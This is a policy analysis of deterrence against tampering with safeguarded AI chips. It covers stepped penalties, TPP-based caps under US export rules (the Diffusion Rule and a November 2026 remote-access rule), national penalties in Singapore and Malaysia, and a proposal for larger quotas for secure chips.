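Aarne and Petrie argue that the worst actors respond least to sanctions. This applies most clearly to a malicious buyer who obtains governed chips illegally and then refuses to verify how it uses them. Such a buyer may never have expected to get more chips. Aarne and Petrie think careful vetting before the sale is probably the only way to stop a determined buyer from smuggling its chips out of the authorities' reach.

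A state trying to win an AI race need not be malicious in this sense, and may be sensitive to ordinary sanctions. It ignores the cutoff because it values winning very highly or doubts that the race is dangerous. A government that sees AI as the key to its survival might put *U(W)* at 5. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, suppliers could then deter it only by convincing it that a cutoff would reduce its chance of winning below 0.22.

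Vetting would help here too, since suppliers can refuse to sell a large stock to a buyer whose ambitions worry them. But they must do so before the sale, and an ambitious government has good reason to hide its plans until the chips arrive. Governments also change, so a stock sold to a cautious leader might belong to a reckless one three years later, with most of the chips still working.

### An owner that expects to lose anyway

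Aarne and Petrie's model assumes that the agreement preserves the balance of power, so that keeping it is worth 1 to both sides. A state that is falling behind might value it less, because it fears that its rival will pull ahead under the agreement through better engineers or a larger economy, or that export controls will tighten whatever it does. If keeping the agreement is worth only 0.5 to this state, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, it will defect whenever its chance of winning is above 0.37. It may therefore defect even if it expects to lose.

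A cutoff has less effect on a state seeking decisive AI advantage because it already expects to be short of chips. It may also doubt that complying would protect its supply. Chinese buyers could reasonably doubt this after the reversals in US policy on H20 exports.

Suspicion can produce the same result without any actual decline. Suppose the owner thinks its rival may already be cheating in secret, and that if both cheat, each has an even chance of winning. If winning is worth 1.5, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a first defector has a 70% chance of winning, the owner does better to cheat once it puts the chance that its rival is cheating above 17%. If a first defector has a 60% chance of winning, that threshold rises to 58%. Anything that reduces the advantage of moving first therefore lets both sides tolerate more suspicion before cheating becomes the better choice.

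But a cutoff reduces that advantage for only one side. American rules reach most of the firms in the chip supply chain, so the United States could cut off a Chinese violator far more easily than anyone could cut off an American one. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could in theory refuse to supply the United States, but it is hard to imagine them doing so over a disputed inspection. The threat of a cutoff would not reassure a Chinese government that suspected American cheating, and that government might resent an agreement that punished only one side. Aarne and Petrie mention deliberately spreading chip production so that no state or bloc could make AI chips alone, which would make the threat more mutual. However, China and the United States are both spending heavily to become less dependent on others for chips.

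With a state in decline, suppliers can do more by making the agreement worth keeping. Aarne and Petrie note that one side can offer concessions to raise the other's *U(C)*. If a guaranteed supply of chips raised the agreement's value to the state above from 0.5 to 0.8, that state would need a 0.59 chance of winning to justify defecting, up from 0.37. The guarantee would have to survive trade disputes and changes of government, and each delivery would add to the chips the state could use if it defected later.

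## Partial penalties, from performance limits to country caps

Suppliers can punish a violator without a full cutoff by selling it fewer, slower or older chips, attaching conditions to each delivery, or restricting sales to every buyer in its country. A partial penalty hurts the violator less than a full cutoff, but it may deter some owners better because suppliers are more likely to carry it out and the violator still has some supply left to lose.

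### Why a penalty should come in steps

If the penalty for any tampering is a full cutoff, an owner that has decided to tamper has no reason to keep the breach small. Suppose it can make a small breach worth 30 to it or a large one worth 50. It would lose 100 from a full cutoff, inspectors detect 80% of breaches of either size, and there is a 50% chance that suppliers cut it off after a detection. Its expected loss from the penalty is 40 for either breach, so on average it would lose 10 by making the small one and gain 10 by making the large one.

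The table uses invented figures to show what changes if suppliers keep the full cutoff for large breaches and use a milder penalty for small ones.

| Cost of the penalty for a small breach | Chance suppliers impose it | Chance they impose a cutoff for a large breach | Net gain, small breach | Net gain, large breach | Owner's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −10 | +10 | Large breach |
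| 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +14 | +10 | Small breach |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +1 | +10 | Large breach |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1 | −6 | Small breach |
| 45 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −2 | −6 | Comply |

The owner complies only when suppliers are fairly reliable in imposing both the mild penalty and the cutoff. If they always impose the mild penalty but often fail to impose the cutoff, the owner goes back to the large breach. Graduated penalties can also lead an owner to commit a breach that the threat of a cutoff alone would have deterred. If the large breach were worth only 35, the owner would comply in the first row and make the small breach in the second.

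Even so, suppliers would probably impose the milder penalty more often, which is a big advantage. In this example, a penalty of 40 that suppliers impose nine times out of ten has an expected loss of 29. A cutoff is two and a half times as severe, but if suppliers impose it only half the time, its expected loss is 40. Suppliers have good reason to hesitate over a cutoff when the evidence is doubtful, because a mistaken cutoff would do far more harm than a short delay.

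Applying penalties in steps also leaves suppliers with some leverage. An owner that has lost half its deliveries can still lose the other half, so it has a reason to let inspectors back in.

To choose the right step, inspectors have to estimate how large the breach is, which they can do by taking a second, larger sample after finding the first altered chip. In a sample of 2,300 chips from the million-chip data centre, they should find about 23 altered ones if the owner altered 1% of its chips, and two or three if it altered 0.1%. But the number of altered chips is only a rough guide to the harm, since a single one may be enough to steal a model.

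A rich owner might accept a mild penalty every year and keep tampering. Repeat offences would therefore have to bring harsher penalties, even if each offence was small.

### Converting TPP into chips

American rules set most of their limits in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Dividing a cap by 15,800 gives its equivalent in H100s.

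The best-known caps come from the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The table converts these caps and a few other limits.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Single chip that needs a licence on speed alone | 4,800 | 0.3 |
| Fastest chip eligible for case-by-case review for China, January 2026 | 21,000 | 1.3 |
| Remote computing for Chinese customers, November 2026 | 12 million | 760 |
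| Diffusion Rule: small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule: one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: one country whose government gives assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: one approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A cap in TPP limits computing power, so a buyer can fill it with many slow chips or fewer fast ones. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, a cap of 790 million TPP allows about 20,000 Blackwell chips.

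Because TPP measures only arithmetic, a buyer under a TPP limit would look for chips with modest arithmetic and fast memory. BIS's January 2026 rule for China prevents this by also requiring a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second for a chip to qualify for case-by-case review. The rules on single chips similarly require a licence for chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they do enough arithmetic for their size, because a buyer could otherwise link many small chips together.

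### What each kind of partial penalty costs the buyer

The next table shows where the owner of the million-chip data centre would end up after three years of each penalty. In this example, the owner would otherwise have bought enough chips to keep pace with a rival whose stock grows 2.6-fold a year, and it loses 10% of its chips a year to breakdowns.

| Penalty, kept up for three years | Owner's computing power as a share of its rival's |
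|---|---|
| Every new generation arrives a year late | 68% |
| Half of its orders | 52% |
| Every new generation arrives two years late | 47% |
| Only enough chips to replace broken ones | 5.7% |
| 50,000 H100-equivalents in total | 4.4% |
| Full cutoff | 4.1% |

A cap on quantity can be almost harmless or almost as bad as a cutoff, depending on how suppliers set it. A cap set as a share of the owner's orders grows with them, while a fixed cap gets tighter every year because everyone else keeps buying. For example, 50,000 H100s were about 0.25% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 and will be about 0.1% at the end of 2026.

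A quantity cap hurts an owner with a fixed task much less. A cap that lets a state replace its broken chips is no penalty if the state only wants to monitor its population, but it would severely hurt a company that trains frontier models.

The two rows on delay assume that performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year and that the owner spends the same amount as before. An owner that receives each generation a year late can buy about two-thirds as much computing power. The true loss would usually be smaller, because old chips get cheaper when new ones arrive. A cloud firm such as CoreWeave, which sells customers early access to new hardware, could lose much more than the table shows. Delay would be the easiest penalty for suppliers to impose during a shortage, since they would only have to move the owner down the queue.

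A limit on performance works differently, because the owner can buy as many of the permitted chips as it likes. Under the January limits, it could buy H200s but no Blackwell chips. It could make up some of the difference by buying more chips, but would need more electricity and buildings to run them. The amount depends on the work. Based on the Artificial Analysis test with coding agents, an owner limited to H200s would need about 24 times as much power as one with GB300s to serve the same number of agents. The disadvantage of older chips is far smaller for training some kinds of model. If manufacturers stop making chips slow enough to qualify, a performance limit becomes close to a cutoff.

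Conditions on a licence burden an honest owner the least. Suppliers could require monthly inspections, a compliance team like the one BIS chose for ZTE, or regular reports on what the chips are doing. These conditions hardly affect *L*, the size of the loss, but they raise *p*, the chance of detecting the next violation, so they burden an owner that plans to tamper again the most.

Suppliers also have to decide whether to penalise a single firm or its whole country. A penalised firm may be able to buy through a new company with a different name. Penalising the whole country blocks that route but also hits every honest buyer there. The United States has tried to write both kinds of limit into its export rules.

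### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Until then, the controls on AI chips had mainly covered China and other countries of concern. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers.

The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally get chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, where BIS presumed denial as before. Every other country was in the middle tier, where BIS offered buyers three routes:

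- A company could receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
- For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until the country had received 50,000 H100s in the three years from 2025 to 2027, and then deny further licences. The cap could double if the country's government gave the United States security assurances.
- A company could apply to become a "validated end user" by accepting strict security measures. Its limit in each country would rise from 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, without counting towards the country's cap.

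BIS set the limits for validated companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. American and allied companies could get a broader approval covering many countries. Companies with this approval could put no more than 25% of their computing power outside the top tier of countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. American companies with this approval also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

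These limits would have made the million-chip data centre nearly impossible in a middle-tier country before 2028. A validated company would have reached its ceiling at 320,000 H100s, and an allied one would have needed more than 14 million worldwide before it could put a million in one place. Capping purchases before any violation helps deterrence by keeping the stock small, so the owner can do less with its chips once suppliers cut it off.

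The same cap can leave a buyer with no future deliveries to lose. A middle-tier country could have used up its ordinary allocation in 2025, leaving suppliers with no ordinary deliveries to withhold for the next two years. BIS had set no allocation for the years after 2027. The limits for validated companies suited deterrence better because they grew by about 50,000 H100s every quarter of 2026. A company that lost its validated status would have lost the next increase and had to compete with other buyers for the country's ordinary allocation of 50,000.

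The caps could have rewarded smugglers, because chips that an owner lost, damaged, moved elsewhere or resold no longer counted towards them. BIS presumably meant to be fair to owners whose chips broke. But an owner that smuggled 5,000 chips to China and reported them lost would have made room for 5,000 more. A cap meant to punish tampering would have to keep counting every chip that the owner can't show to inspectors.

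### Objections and withdrawal

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Burga, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, sets out the economic objection to blanket restrictions. To stop smuggling, they have to cover every country smugglers might use as well as the target country. Such broad restrictions weaken American chip firms and, over time, encourage foreign buyers to design American parts out of their products. For example, the Diffusion Rule restricted countries such as Poland, Iceland, Turkey and Colombia, which had faced no limits on AI chips before and weren't suspected of widespread diversion.

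Burga also thought the rule was too weak in its exception for small orders, which had no countrywide limit. A smuggler could set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars, and thirty such companies could have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the country's ordinary allocation for three years.

Industry and several US allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months, during which the old text stayed in the regulations and it was unclear which parts still applied.

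BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. It kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips that contain American technology, and an exception for companies that make or store chips. No country had to comply with the caps, so they provide no evidence on whether a national quota changes how governments behave. Buyers can see from the episode how quickly the United States can abandon a published three-year schedule.

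### The November 2026 rule

The rescission was part of a larger rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule mainly targets the renting of chips abroad, which gave Chinese companies access to roughly a million H100-equivalents. Such renting had been legal because BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains this history.

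A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Wiley also reports that the threshold is 12 million TPP. That is about $19 million of H100s at $25,000 each, so the rule covers even modest rentals. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, as Morrison Foerster notes, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's computing between linked sites. Computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media is exempt.

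The rule also covers chips an owner already has. If a data centre starts renting to Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Operators that were already doing so must get one by the February deadline.

Two other parts of the rule are relevant to partial penalties. BIS requires the new licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there, and the commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Sales to American-owned buyers are exempt only if the seller reports them. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to convince a factory that their design isn't a controlled AI chip. TSMC needed this kind of check when Huawei ordered dies through intermediaries.

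BIS lists what it may do to countries that tolerate evasion:

- restrict imports from them into the United States;
- require new licences for their purchases of advanced chips;
- lower their status in the American export-control system;
- put the foreign firms or people involved on the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them.

The penalties on the list vary widely in severity, which is a start towards a stepped system. But BIS doesn't specify which conduct brings which penalty, how long each lasts, or what a country must do to end one, so a government could reasonably fear the harshest penalty or hope for none.

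All of these penalties are for evading export rules, not for tampering. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Suppose a Malaysian company disabled the safeguards on its chips to train a forbidden model for itself. If it rented nothing to Chinese companies and kept the chips where they were, the rule would give BIS no obvious reason to punish it. BIS could apply the same penalties to tampering, but it would first need governed chips and inspectors.

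### Punishing a country for one firm

Singapore is an early test of national penalties. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that Washington wanted to crack down on companies like Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore. The new US licence requirement covers every non-American buyer in the country. American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep importing chips without a licence, while their local competitors have to apply for one.

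The theory behind a national penalty is that it makes the government police its own companies. If every company in Singapore suffers for what Megaspeed did, Singapore has a strong reason to stop other companies from doing the same. Its government responded within hours, promising to act against companies that break its laws. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who wrote that it does "not condone" companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (CNA, 2026) reports that Malaysia told its data centres to comply two days after BIS released the rule. Malaysia has a lot to protect, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

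These statements are weak evidence that the theory works. Singapore was already investigating Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro before the rule came out. Its home affairs ministry complained that American investigators had done little to help, despite repeated requests. A government can't police a firm for another country that won't share its evidence, however severe the penalty.

The harm to bystanders is clearer. Suppose ten firms in a country would each lose 100 if suppliers cut them off, and one of them tampers with its chips. If suppliers cut off only that firm, it loses 100 and the other nine lose nothing. If suppliers instead halve deliveries to the whole country, each firm loses roughly 50, so the violator faces half the penalty and the nine honest firms lose about 450 in total.

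The government could correct this if it controlled who received the remaining chips. It could give the violator none and share them among the other nine, who would then each get about 56% of their orders instead of 50%. The others would still lose chips over a violation they hadn't committed. In practice, few governments allocate chips among private companies, and the American licences for Singapore go to individual sellers.

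Honest firms in the region have started to ask for help. *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026) reports calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance and support for companies facing the licences. *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Singapore wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses.

Burga's fear that restrictions push buyers towards foreign suppliers seems premature for these countries. Huawei has few chips to spare for Malaysia. A Malaysian company that can't get Nvidia chips is more likely to rent from an American cloud firm, since American-owned data centres there are exempt. That protects the American lead, but it also gives the region's governments reason to suspect that the penalty serves American business. This suspicion would make them less willing to police their own firms and give them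 more reason to buy Chinese chips once enough were available.

Washington imposed licence requirements on the whole of Singapore on 19 November, four days before it blacklisted Megaspeed. Under a stepped system for tampering, suppliers would instead punish the firm first and give its government the evidence and a deadline. They would restrict the country only if the government protected the firm or did nothing.

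Two situations justify starting with a cap on the country rather than a penalty on the firm. If the state ordered the tampering, penalizing the firm is useless, because the government can buy chips through another company and move them to the same project. If the violator keeps reappearing under new names, a national cap may be the only limit it can't avoid. In both situations, suppliers need evidence of who is behind the violation, which inspecting chips won't provide.

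### Larger quotas for more secure chips

A quota can also reward buyers for choosing chips that are hard to misuse, and Burga proposes that BIS use one this way. In middle-tier countries where BIS suspects smuggling, a company could receive only 200 ordinary H100s a year without a licence, down from 1,700. It could still receive up to 1,700 if the chips had a "High Security" certificate.

To qualify, a chip would need to let BIS check regularly that it hadn't been moved to a forbidden country, or become much less useful for training powerful models if it had been moved to one. It would also have to be tamper-resistant or tamper-evident. Burga wants the cost of removing the safeguards to rise with the number of chips, which would make it harder for an owner to unlock a whole data centre with one software trick.

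Location checks could come first. A secure server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply, which shows roughly how far away the chip can be. The latest chips can already do this, and Burga would accept these checks 60 days after the rule was published. Chips that restrict their own use need more research, so they would qualify after ten months at the earliest. Chipmakers would have to prove that their safeguards work, because BIS has too few staff to test them. Burga would not offer the deal to China or Russia, arguing that a determined state could probably defeat any safeguard.

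Burga's precedent is from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it strongly enough. Large American cloud companies now advertise that they meet the standard. This is encouraging evidence that sellers will meet a standard to get easier access to a market, but weaker evidence about buyers, because encryption protects the company that uses it, while governed chips limit what the buyer can do.

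The proposal mainly targets smuggling, and its penalty for tampering would fall on the wrong party. If BIS found that a chip's safeguards no longer worked, it could revoke that model's certificate. Every honest buyer of the model would then lose the larger quota, while the owner that had defeated the safeguards would keep the chips it already had. To deter tampering, the larger quota would have to depend on each owner's inspection record. An owner caught altering its chips would have its quota cut by 88%, from 1,700 chips a year to 200, and could earn the rest back through clean inspections.

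Quotas of this size are too small to matter to the owner of a million chips, but the same design could work on a larger scale. Under the Diffusion Rule's version, a company could reach 320,000 H100s in one country only if it accepted security measures. Burga notes that these included proof that the chips were still where they should be. A supplier could hold each quarter's chips until the ones it had already delivered passed inspection. The owner would then always have another delivery to lose, and a suspicious supplier could withhold it.

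BIS would need a new legal basis for such quotas, because in November it removed some of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions. The new licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil could provide one. Singapore has asked for trusted access, and BIS could grant larger licences there to companies that buy governed chips and let inspectors examine them. It would have to offer enough chips to make monitoring worthwhile.
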